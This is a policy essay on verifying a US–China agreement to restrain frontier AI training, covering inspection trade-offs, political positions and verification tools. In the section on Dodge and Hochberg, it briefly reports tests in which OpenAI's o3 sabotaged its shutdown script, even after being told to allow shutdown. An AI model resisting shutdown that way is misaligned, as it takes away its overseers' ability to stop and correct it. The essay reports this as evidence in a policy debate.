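Whole-lab inspection depends on governments opening their leading laboratories to a rival, and events in 2026 give little sign that they would. In July a US congressional commission on relations with China visited the country for the first time in seven years. Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that several of China's leading technology companies would not even meet the delegation. American companies are no more open. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee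 that Anthropic refuses its models to any company in the world that is majority-owned from China. An inspector with access to the code would learn far more than a paying customer does.

Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand for more than two decades. But counting warheads does not teach anyone how to build better ones, while reading a company's training code might teach a rival how to build better AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. This worked because METR is not a competitor and could see the material without using it. If the inspector works for a rival, the rival has the information as soon as the inspector reads the file, which makes inspection hard to tell apart from espionage.

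They reply that many of these secrets already leak. Staff move between companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company's internal chat. States can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks and tamper with hardware before it is delivered. If a country tried to race ahead, its rival would soon have its methods, so inspectors would expose little more. There is some evidence for this. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood described how OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to an American model through fraudulent accounts and training a new model on the answers. Google, Anthropic and xAI have made similar accusations. But distillation copies much of what a model can do without revealing how its makers trained it, and the American companies want it stopped. They are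 unlikely to accept it as a reason to give up their other secrets.

The reply depends on how much inspectors would learn beyond what already leaks. Suppose, in the 100-point illustration, that their knowledge would move 10 points from the leader to the follower if the deal later collapsed into a race, leaving the leader with 35 and the follower with 40. At a *q* of 0.9, the deals that hold would then run from 45 to 57, instead of from 49 to 66. A deal would still be possible, but the leader's best one would be nine points worse. If the inspectors' knowledge moved more than about 23 points, the follower would not keep any deal that the leader was willing to sign. If Choussat and Khoja are right, most of that loss has already happened and is included in the current value of racing, so the leader gives up little by admitting inspectors.

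The Scramble instead assumes that during a pause China could no longer distil new American models or study new American discoveries, which is part of why it expects China to need 10 to 14 months. Whole-lab inspection would show Chinese officials the research that produced the American lead. A leading power that accepts a pause because it expects to keep its lead will therefore prefer shallow inspections, which makes the two proposals harder to combine than they look.

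Choussat and Khoja do not expect either government to agree now. They think mass unemployment, terrorism or a military scare could quickly create the will, and that China would then have a strong incentive to accept if the United States had slowed down at home and offered mutual audits. A snub in July is therefore weak evidence of what frightened leaders would do. But how frightened they must be before they agree depends on what the inspectors would see. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, values new tools because they could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Amodo similarly wants outsiders to check a few narrow claims while model weights and training data stay hidden. If they are right, better technology could partly substitute for political will, and a less intrusive check could make a deal possible after a smaller scare.

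Some low-technology checks are also unintrusive. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes replacing the high-speed cables between racks of servers, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ordinary connections that carry perhaps 100 megabytes. Large training runs need chips in many racks to exchange data constantly, so a link 4,000 times slower would make them far harder, while finished models could keep answering users. An inspector can see whether the fast cables are there while learning almost nothing about the models. The check would miss research that fits on a few machines, so each side could keep improving its algorithms in private, and the limit would become less effective each month.

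## The case that verification cannot create a deal and may hinder one

Swapping out network cables is an attractive check because it reveals so little to the inspector. Most checks reveal much more, and some political scientists think this is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their arms. If they are right, better verification may not make a deal more likely, because one side would need more access to be convinced than the other could safely give. Other sceptics doubt that both sides want restraint at all.

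### Too little access or too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) begin *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* with a version of Fearon's puzzle about war. Arming wastes money that both sides could save by agreeing on the outcome beforehand, yet they hardly ever do. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can show that it is complying by letting its rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states refuse inspections.

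In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond with war or with an arms build-up of its own. The second state always has its spies and satellites. The first can add to these by admitting inspectors, permitting overflights or handing over records. It will keep a deal only if cheating would cost it at least as much as it would gain, which requires

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

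λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival notices work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the surplus that the deal preserves, *W* is what the cheater could get from a conflict once armed, *V* is what it gets if caught, *k* is the cost of arming, and δ is again the weight on the next period. The left-hand side is the reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. The right-hand side is the net gain from arming. A more decisive weapon increases that gain, so τ has to be higher.

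Access also has an upper limit. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may learn how to attack it. If they would learn so much that their government would gain more by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the deal, the inspected state will foresee this and refuse to let them in. When deterring cheating requires more access than is safe, no level of access can support a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the same problem arises when both states can arm and inspect each other.

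Conversely, the theory implies that if access revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always strike a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Suppose one of them could build a decisive weapon quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slow state would notice a breakout at once and respond just as it would have without a deal. The deal would leave it no worse off militarily, and both states would save the cost of arming. This result assumes that both know what a conflict would bring, so the two optimists described earlier, who each expect to do well in the race, would still find no acceptable terms.

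In the 100-point illustration, with a *q* of 0.8, a monitoring burden of 10 points for each side left only the deals from 55 to 60, and a burden of 12.5 would leave only the deal at 57.5. Those burdens were fixed, but wider access normally exposes more secrets. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that satellites and spies give a *q* of 0.5 at no extra loss, and that each further 0.1 takes 4 points from each side, or 7 for a more sensitive technology.

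| Chance of timely detection (*q*) | Loss to each side at 4 points per 0.1 | Deals that hold | Loss to each side at 7 points per 0.1 | Deals that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | none | 7 | none |
| 0.7 | 8 | 57 to 58 | 14 | none |
| 0.75 | 10 | 55 to 60 | 17.5 | none |
| 0.8 | 12 | 57 to 58 | 21 | none |
| 0.9 | 16 | none | 28 | none |

With the smaller loss from access, some deal holds for any *q* between about 0.69 and 0.81, but raising detection to 0.9 destroys it. With the larger loss, the two sides can accept a *q* of only 0.68, just short of what would stop them cheating. Treating the harm as a flat loss is simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, in which access does harm by improving the inspecting side's prospects if the deal collapses, but it limits what the negotiators can agree to in much the same way.

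### What officials feared inspectors would see

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed involved presidential palaces or the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam Hussein also lived in them, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons also protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took each refusal as further evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war if Iraq could have shown that its programmes had stopped without endangering Saddam. Their conclusion assumes that weapons were Washington's main reason for fighting.

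Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and governments thought only inspectors could tell which kind they were making. The British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and Britain was safe only as long as other countries didn't know.

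In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but Washington wanted inspections and Moscow refused them. In the later SALT I talks, they agreed to limit missile launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites, which let each side count launchers reliably but not the missiles themselves. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give more credit to changes in the rockets. By then the Soviet Union was putting its military missiles in underground silos and launching its space rockets from well-known surface sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Both explanations could be right, but the second suggests that a state can make its compliance easier to verify by keeping permitted and forbidden activities in different places.

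The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused. The evidence that it caused some of the arming is strongest where officials privately admitted the danger, as the Admiralty did and as Saddam's circle did on captured recordings.

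### Where AI data centres fall

Vaynman and Volpe use two factors to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Inspectors need more access when the uses are harder to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector is likely to see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe applied both measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

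| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970: almost no deals |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The one agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

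Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. This is a forecast, not a finding, because AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied and they deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. They were also thinking of military AI systems, whereas a restraint deal would limit the development of powerful models for any purpose. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing, whoever was doing it.

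A data centre's position depends on what the rule limits. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a large training cluster is a visible physical installation. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, which makes it highly integrated. A limit on the size or number of data centres would be something like a limit on battleships, which governments can check mostly from outside. A limit on what the chips may compute belongs in the dead zone, because inspectors have to look inside machines that do many other things.

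IFP wants precise rules because blunt ones stop too much useful work, but precise rules expose the most secrets. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar choice that the powers faced between the world wars. They could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell military ones from civilian ones, but they would have lost every civilian lorry.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think a project to build superintelligence would be much easier to control. Such a project would need the largest data centres, and no economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. States could also keep the training clusters separate from the computers their armed forces use. That would help, but states would have to rearrange their data centres, because companies don't use them that way now. Katzke and Futerman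 accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much smaller runs.

### When better analysis makes access harder to get

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers a modest deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, records of chip use and data on network traffic. The same data could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are, or how reliable a country's computing base is. The inspected side also has to worry about what its rival could learn from the stored data in a few years, with better AI.

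Espionage and verification have always overlapped. *The technology of verification*, from the peace research institute SIPRI, describes their instruments as exactly the same. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier. Daley goes further, describing a feedback loop in which better analysis catches more cheating but also extracts more secrets, so the inspected side hands over less data. The rival then becomes less sure that the inspected side is complying. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying and leads the inspected side to share even less.

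The loop is plausible, but it need not leave the two sides worse off. In the illustration, if better software raises detection and exposure in the same proportion, they can reduce the access they grant and end up exactly where they were. They are worse off only if exposure grows faster than detection, or if someone keeps raising the standard of proof. Daley doesn't measure how fast AI is increasing detection or exposure.

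There is better evidence that the standard of proof changes. Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* covers the nuclear test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. Daley concludes from her history that instruments show how likely a violation is to escape notice, but politicians decide how much of that risk to accept. They did so in 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. It was physically possible to muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, though how practical this was depended on geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that most favoured the cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty.

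Even the official American definition of adequate verification has grown stricter. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, the negotiator Paul Nitze asked in the 1980s only for the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. For the next big missile treaty, Secretary of State James Baker also wanted to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. In the 4-point version of the illustration, a *q* of 0.75 supports a decent range of deals. An opponent can rule them all out without arguing against restraint by persuading the legislature to insist on 0.85, because each side would then lose 14 points.

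Coe and Vaynman think such quarrels matter only because access is dangerous. If access were harmless, governments could adopt whatever monitoring satisfied their most suspicious faction. This is a good answer to people who sincerely doubt a treaty, but it doesn't address opponents who don't want one. The Reagan administration called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable, but according to an analysis reported by SIPRI, many of its officials opposed the very idea of a ban. A more recent comparison also suggests that politics matters separately from technical need. AMC Insights (2026) scored the intensity of verification in different treaties and found that high-risk treaties averaged about 14 points more than low-risk ones. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, compared with 36.47 for the Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights, and the analysis attributed such exceptions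 mainly to politics.

### Whether both sides want restraint

All this assumes that a deal could suit both sides. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that analysts should settle why adversaries would negotiate before they ask how to enforce the result. Daley says of his own proposal that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". The leading power may value warning of what its rival is doing if it expects its advantage to be temporary, but it has no reason to help that rival keep up if it expects to win lasting dominance.

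Suppose the leader in the illustration expects 80 points from the race, after its costs, while the follower still expects 30. As with the two optimists, no deal would satisfy both. If the follower came to agree with the leader and expected only 5, deals giving the leader between 80 and 95 points would become possible. For the follower, these would amount to a negotiated surrender, which few governments would sign before they had to.

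The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states ever willingly limit capabilities they consider critical. This is too sweeping, since the naval powers did limit their battleships, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated missiles that threatened Moscow and much of Europe. The institute also says that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. This point deserves more attention than it usually gets, because verification deters nobody if the side that detects a breach does nothing about it.

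Katzke and Futerman's view is furthest from that of a leader expecting dominance. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing to build it self-defeating. A project that could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent gives the rival a reason to attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat the strongest armies would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, a handful of people could use it to overpower their own government, including a democratic one.

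On this view the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it thinks the other will. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even fairly poor verification would be enough. The 100-point illustration instead assumes that the leader gains by cheating, since it gets 85 points from an uncaught breakout and only 57 from complying. If both sides came to see a breakout as a likely disaster, and valued it at 50 for the leader and 40 for the follower, an agreed split of 57 to 43 would hold without monitoring.

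The argument's weakness is that it depends on leaders believing in the dangers and believing that their rivals do too. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which these beliefs are not enough to produce restraint. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Inspections that brought the second figure below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. Verification would not sway a government that was sure of lasting dominance, and two governments that were both afraid of winning the race would need little of it. Ready-made verification is most useful between governments that fear the race but would still take a secret lead if they could get one.

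### Tools that reveal only compliance

The usual reply to the trade-off is to build instruments that reveal only whether a rival is complying. Coe and Vaynman's theory supports this, since they think a deal is always possible when access is harmless. The instruments would not have to be perfect. In the illustration, reducing the loss that comes with detection from 7 points to 4 creates a range of deals where none existed.

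The INF Treaty shows that inspections can be designed to check compliance while limiting what else they reveal. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but the government dropped the idea after officials in Washington realized it would let Soviet inspectors into even the Kellogg's cereal factory. Inspectors still needed a way to monitor a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the plant's exit that could measure a missile's second stage inside its closed canister without revealing the rest of the design. Even so, Coe and Vaynman note, the Soviets later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. Inspections also seemed less dangerous than before because Soviet political leaders had decided that their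 generals were hiding disorder more than military strength.

A third party could instead see everything and report only violations. Both sides would then have to trust it to be impartial and to keep their secrets, and they might not, given that the inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated.

Daley wants AI monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that they separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could limit leaks to a hostile state, and Daley calls the idea conjecture. Inspectors at a single missile factory had one exit to scan, whereas a monitor of AI training may need reports from many sites for years. Each report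 might be harmless alone, but an intelligence agency could combine them with satellite images, power use and hiring records, and no agreed protocol can limit what it infers.

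## The case for widening the lead first

Some American officials and analysts see little point in designing monitors for a deal they don't want yet, or at all. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China, said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress sees two possible readings of this. Bessent may object only because he expects China to refuse, in which case Chinese cooperation could change his mind. Or Washington might decline to pause even if China agreed. Verification could matter a great deal on the first reading but hardly at all on the second.

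Most of what Bessent has said in 2026 fits the second reading better. In May he called it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In June he said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In an October interview he said "We cannot lose our lead", because the United States would then lose leverage over China, but he also said that American AI companies "should slow down" of their own accord (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026).

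In his latest major statement, on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods does not limit what either country may build. Leverage is worth having only if Washington would eventually trade it for something. In these statements, Bessent does not say what limit he would want China to accept or how long a lead the US would need before it started bargaining over one.

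### The argument against any deal

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) would not bargain over restraint however long the lead. They think China favours AI arms control for two reasons. China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They think it also intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. Dodge and Hochberg say China has long treated trade agreements this way, enjoying access to foreign markets while using state power to stop its partners from enforcing their side of the bargain.

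Advocates of widening the lead first consider meaningful verification "almost impossible" against a hostile regime. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing message, and an inspector checking the inventory would not see the change in use. They would instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and talent, and develop American AI as fast as possible.

The phishing example shows that inspectors can't police every use of a finished model. But a restraint deal would limit the training of new ones, and Dodge and Hochberg don't examine any particular way of detecting that. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing these claims.)

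Widening the lead first also depends on knowing where chips go, and its advocates describe how badly the United States tracks them now. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If Washington can't trace chips well enough to check a treaty, it will struggle to deny them to China. Export controls can tolerate more leakage than a treaty, though, because they still slow China down if they miss a tenth of the chips, while that many in a secret data centre might be enough to wreck a deal.

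Dodge and Hochberg are less persuasive about speed. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI. But o3 is an American model, and keeping chips from China would not make it safer.

### Buying time and leverage

IFP also wants a longer American lead, but to prepare for managing the risks of automated research, possibly with China. It favors talking to Beijing while the lead is being built, so its position is not strictly "lead first, talks later".

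By IFP's figures, the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but American companies have only about ten times as much to use. IFP blames four gaps in the controls:

- Washington has approved sales of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in others.
- Chip factories such as TSMC and Samsung may be supplying Chinese front companies in third countries.
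- Chinese companies can legally rent the best American chips through cloud services. The White House says Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

IFP asks Congress to close these gaps and to pass the MATCH Act, which would push allies to stop selling China immersion lithography machines. IFP considers these machines the most important chokepoint in making AI chips. It also wants AI companies to have legal protection when they share information about distillation. An American industry group estimates that stopping distillation would gain about seven months, though the companies behind such estimates have an interest in the answer. IFP thinks all these measures could, in the best case, extend the lead from about eight months to over two years.

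The extra time matters because caution is less risky for a leader when its rival is far behind. Suppose American companies stopped advancing for six months to work on safety while Chinese companies continued at their usual speed. An eight-month lead would shrink to two months, but a two-year lead would still be a year and a half. A longer lead also makes a secret breakout by the follower less dangerous.

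In the 100-point illustration, suppose tighter controls raised the leader's outside option from 45 to 60 and cut the follower's from 30 to 15. Suppose also that the value of an uncaught breakout rose from 85 to 90 for the leader and fell from 70 to 45 for the follower. Some deal would then hold at any *q* of about 0.58 or above, compared with 0.69 before, but the terms would also change.

| At a *q* of 0.8 | Present lead | Longer lead |
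|---|---|---|
| Leader's share in deals that hold | 53 to 62 | 66 to 79 |
| Follower's share in deals that hold | 38 to 47 | 21 to 34 |

If the leader widens its lead before negotiating, it can accept weaker monitoring and still get more from a deal. The follower would have to settle for less than it could have had before the controls, so the leader has a reason to wait.

IFP accepts that the lead is fragile. AI companies can't currently stop a capable state from stealing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a successful theft could wipe out much of the lead at once. IFP therefore wants the government to build a highly secure data centre. RAND, a research organisation, estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million. Better methods also reduce the computation needed to train a given model, perhaps tenfold or more each year. Chip controls can delay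 China in developing dangerous capabilities, but they are unlikely to prevent it.

Some of these measures would directly help verification by making it easier to count China's chips later. IFP wants a registry of chip sales and supports a bill that would require exported AI chips to confirm their location. But counting could become harder if controls on finished chips led China to make its own and controls on chipmaking tools failed to stop it, because American sales records would then cover a shrinking share of China's computing power.

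### What Beijing asks for

Chinese officials say they want to cooperate. On 19 May the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China and the United States, as two major AI powers, should work together to promote AI development and governance. President Xi has also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as an attempt to set the rules in China's favour.

A post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which observers widely took as a signal of China's conditions for the September talks, was more specific. As the Center for American Progress quotes it in translation, the first condition was a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". The request is reasonable, but American policy makes it hard to meet, because Washington defends its chip controls partly on security grounds while Bessent describes staying ahead as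 a goal in itself.

The second condition was that American rules must first bind American companies. The post argued that Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and the federal government has delayed or restricted releases by both OpenAI and Anthropic while exempting Chinese models that anyone can download. That assessment seems too generous. The federal rules are secret, so Beijing can't confirm that they bind American companies, and Illinois law won't require independent audits until January 2028.

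In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai call chip controls the most "readily verifiable test" of whether either side is sincere. Around the time of the May summit, the US government approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. But the rules gave Washington a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering and hidden access. Nvidia had delivered none by the time the article appeared. The scholars think China is unlikely to accept such "conditional approval" in place of fair market access.

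They describe the debate in Washington as a choice between keeping American dominance and letting China catch up. They stop short of saying that a restraint deal would freeze China in second place, but a Chinese official could understandably fear this, since a pause would stop both sides where they are while the United States is ahead. Anthropic has given that official more cause for suspicion. During the May summit it published a report on AI leadership in 2028, which Fudan presents as a call to slow China's AI development, and a few months later it was asking for coordinated pacing.

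Each side therefore expects a deal to help the other, and which side is right depends on the terms. A cap on the largest training runs would probably help the follower if it did not restrict algorithms or chip production, whereas a pause combined with continued chip controls would favour the leader.

### Whether pressure brings China to the table

Bessent argues that the US lead in AI produces talks, and his evidence is that China has agreed to talk. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) quotes him making this argument to the Economic Club of New York in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), under a headline that accuses him of talking nonsense. But the two governments had already held a formal AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. According to Fudan University, the planned second round never reached the agenda after the second Trump administration took office in early 2025. The United States was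 ahead in AI throughout, so a lead may help to interest China in talks, but it isn't enough to produce them.

China may also be interested for a reason that gives Washington little leverage. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party worries less about its own laboratories than about an American one that rushes out a model nobody can control. If so, a longer American lead could well make Beijing more eager to talk, but mainly about restraining American companies. That would fit CCTV's second condition.

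The record on chips as a source of leverage is mixed. Trump said in May that China had not approved purchases of the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips. Chinese products made up more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, by Fudan's figures, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 runs on several domestic chips. This suggests that China responds to pressure by trying to rely less on American chips. But if the White House is right about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, leading Chinese companies still want the best American chips badly enough to rent them abroad. In that case the United States still has leverage, although using it encourages China to become less dependent on American chips.

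China has retaliated against American pressure in other areas. On 22 June, after the Pentagon labelled several Chinese technology companies as linked to the military, Beijing barred 46 American companies from government purchasing, as 观察者网 reports. The same day, it put ten American organisations, including two rare-earth producers, on an export control list. These moves show that China has supplies of its own to withhold, but they concerned trade and defence, so they aren't evidence of how it would respond to an offer on AI restraint.

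Pressure is also useless as leverage unless China believes that a deal would end it. If China expects the chip controls to continue whatever it signs, it has no reason to make concessions to get them lifted. IFP's programme is weak here because it combines controls that look permanent with talks on verification, but doesn't specify which controls Washington might relax in exchange for verified limits. An offer to sell more chips to audited data centres would be easy for China to check, because it would see whether the chips arrived. Washington could still cut off supplies later, so China, too, would have to worry about whether the other side would keep its word.

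### What verification can do about bad faith

Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China would cheat weakens the case for a deal less than it seems to, because the 100-point illustration already assumes that both sides will cheat whenever they stand to gain. Dodge and Hochberg also make the stronger claim that Beijing would cheat even when cheating didn't benefit it.

Suppose the leader fears it is dealing with such a government, and the two sides agree to split the points 57 to 43. If the follower breaks out, the leader returns to a race worth 45 points if it catches the breakout in time, and gets 30 if it doesn't. At a *q* of 0.9, signing with a certain cheat gives the leader 43.5 on average, slightly less than racing. Verification can't make that deal worth having, but the leader is seldom certain that the follower will cheat. At the same *q*, signing beats racing if the leader thinks there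 is at least a 12 per cent chance that the follower will comply. At a *q* of 0.5, the threshold is about 39 per cent.

Good monitoring lets a government sign an agreement with a rival it deeply distrusts, because it loses little if the rival cheats. This works only if the leader can resume development at full strength. If the follower spent the pause catching up, the leader would have lost some of its lead by the time it exposed the breach. A longer initial lead would make it better able to absorb that loss.

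The leader must also act on what it finds. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to stop it. This is a better objection to AI restraint than their claim that nobody could detect a violation, because better monitoring wouldn't overcome it. Suppose the leader in the illustration would respond to only half of the breakouts it caught. At a *q* of 0.9, a follower weighing the odds would keep the deal only if the leader took no more than 48 points. The leader would keep the deal only if it got at least 49, so no deal would hold.

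## Which verification tools could be used now

A tool for detecting breaches may meet some of three tests of readiness but not others: it works when the owner of the chips cooperates, it has withstood skilled attempts to fool it, and the rival has agreed to its use. Engineers cannot secure that agreement in advance. Satellites don't need the rival's permission, but most of the newer tools do, and hostile testing of them has barely begun.

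### Why the expert assessments seem to disagree

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believe their draft treaty would be "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence if governments implemented it today. IFP judged in 2026 that no technical method of verification is mature. Both judgments can be right because the treaty hardly relies on those methods.

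Under the treaty, governments would gather almost all AI chips into monitored buildings and give inspectors continuous physical access. Inspectors would work out whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this is enough for any site that inspectors know about, since the operator can cut the power to a whole building from a single point.

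The treaty is "sufficient" only if governments accept large losses, find nearly all the chips, ban research into better algorithms, and police that ban with interviews, whistleblowers and spies. In 2025, Scher and colleagues warned that delay could weaken the plan. By their figures, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold by itself.

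In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that rules on computing in data centres could become verifiable "within a few years". They deliberately chose difficult conditions, assuming that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty must cover even that work. Under these assumptions, they rated the rules as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. IFP counted barely 50 people in the whole field, which suggests that this effort has hardly begun.

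Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could verify a deal alone, and several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a cheat could get around the technical layers until much more research has been done. The human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, though nobody knows how much. These conclusions apply to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and smaller ones might escape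 notice.

Combining the human layers could make a big difference to a deal. To use invented numbers, if whistleblowers, interviews and spies would each catch a breakout 40 per cent of the time and failed independently, all three would miss it only 22 per cent of the time. That gives a *q* of 0.78, above the 0.69 that the 100-point illustration requires. But they would probably fail together, because a small, loyal team would produce no whistleblowers, lie well in interviews and leave spies few people to recruit.

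*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most of the tools it surveyed needed years of research, but that greater access can often replace technology. An inspector who can walk through a data centre, count the chips and put up cameras doesn't need a chip that reports its own location. The checks negotiators could use now are therefore mostly intrusive, and most of the discreet ones still have to be developed.

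### The tools compared

| Tool | What it can show | State of development in late 2026 | Time its developers or reviewers expect | What it reveals about the inspected side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips each owner has | Usable; public data link 78% of chips to an owner | None for a first count | Customers and total computing power |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres | In use; reliable only above about 10 megawatts | None for satellites; power records need the utilities' help | Site locations and sizes, and electricity use |
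| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present, switched off or cut off from fast networks | Deployable now | None for the technology; trained inspectors are scarce | Whatever inspectors can see, including code if they may read it |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | In use; effectiveness unknown | Little preparation | No fixed limit |
| Power meters and network taps | Roughly what chips are doing (meters); a record of data traffic that the owner can't alter later (taps) | Designs and early pilots | A few months for a small team to build a demonstration tap | Activity levels; from taps, only coded fingerprints of the traffic |
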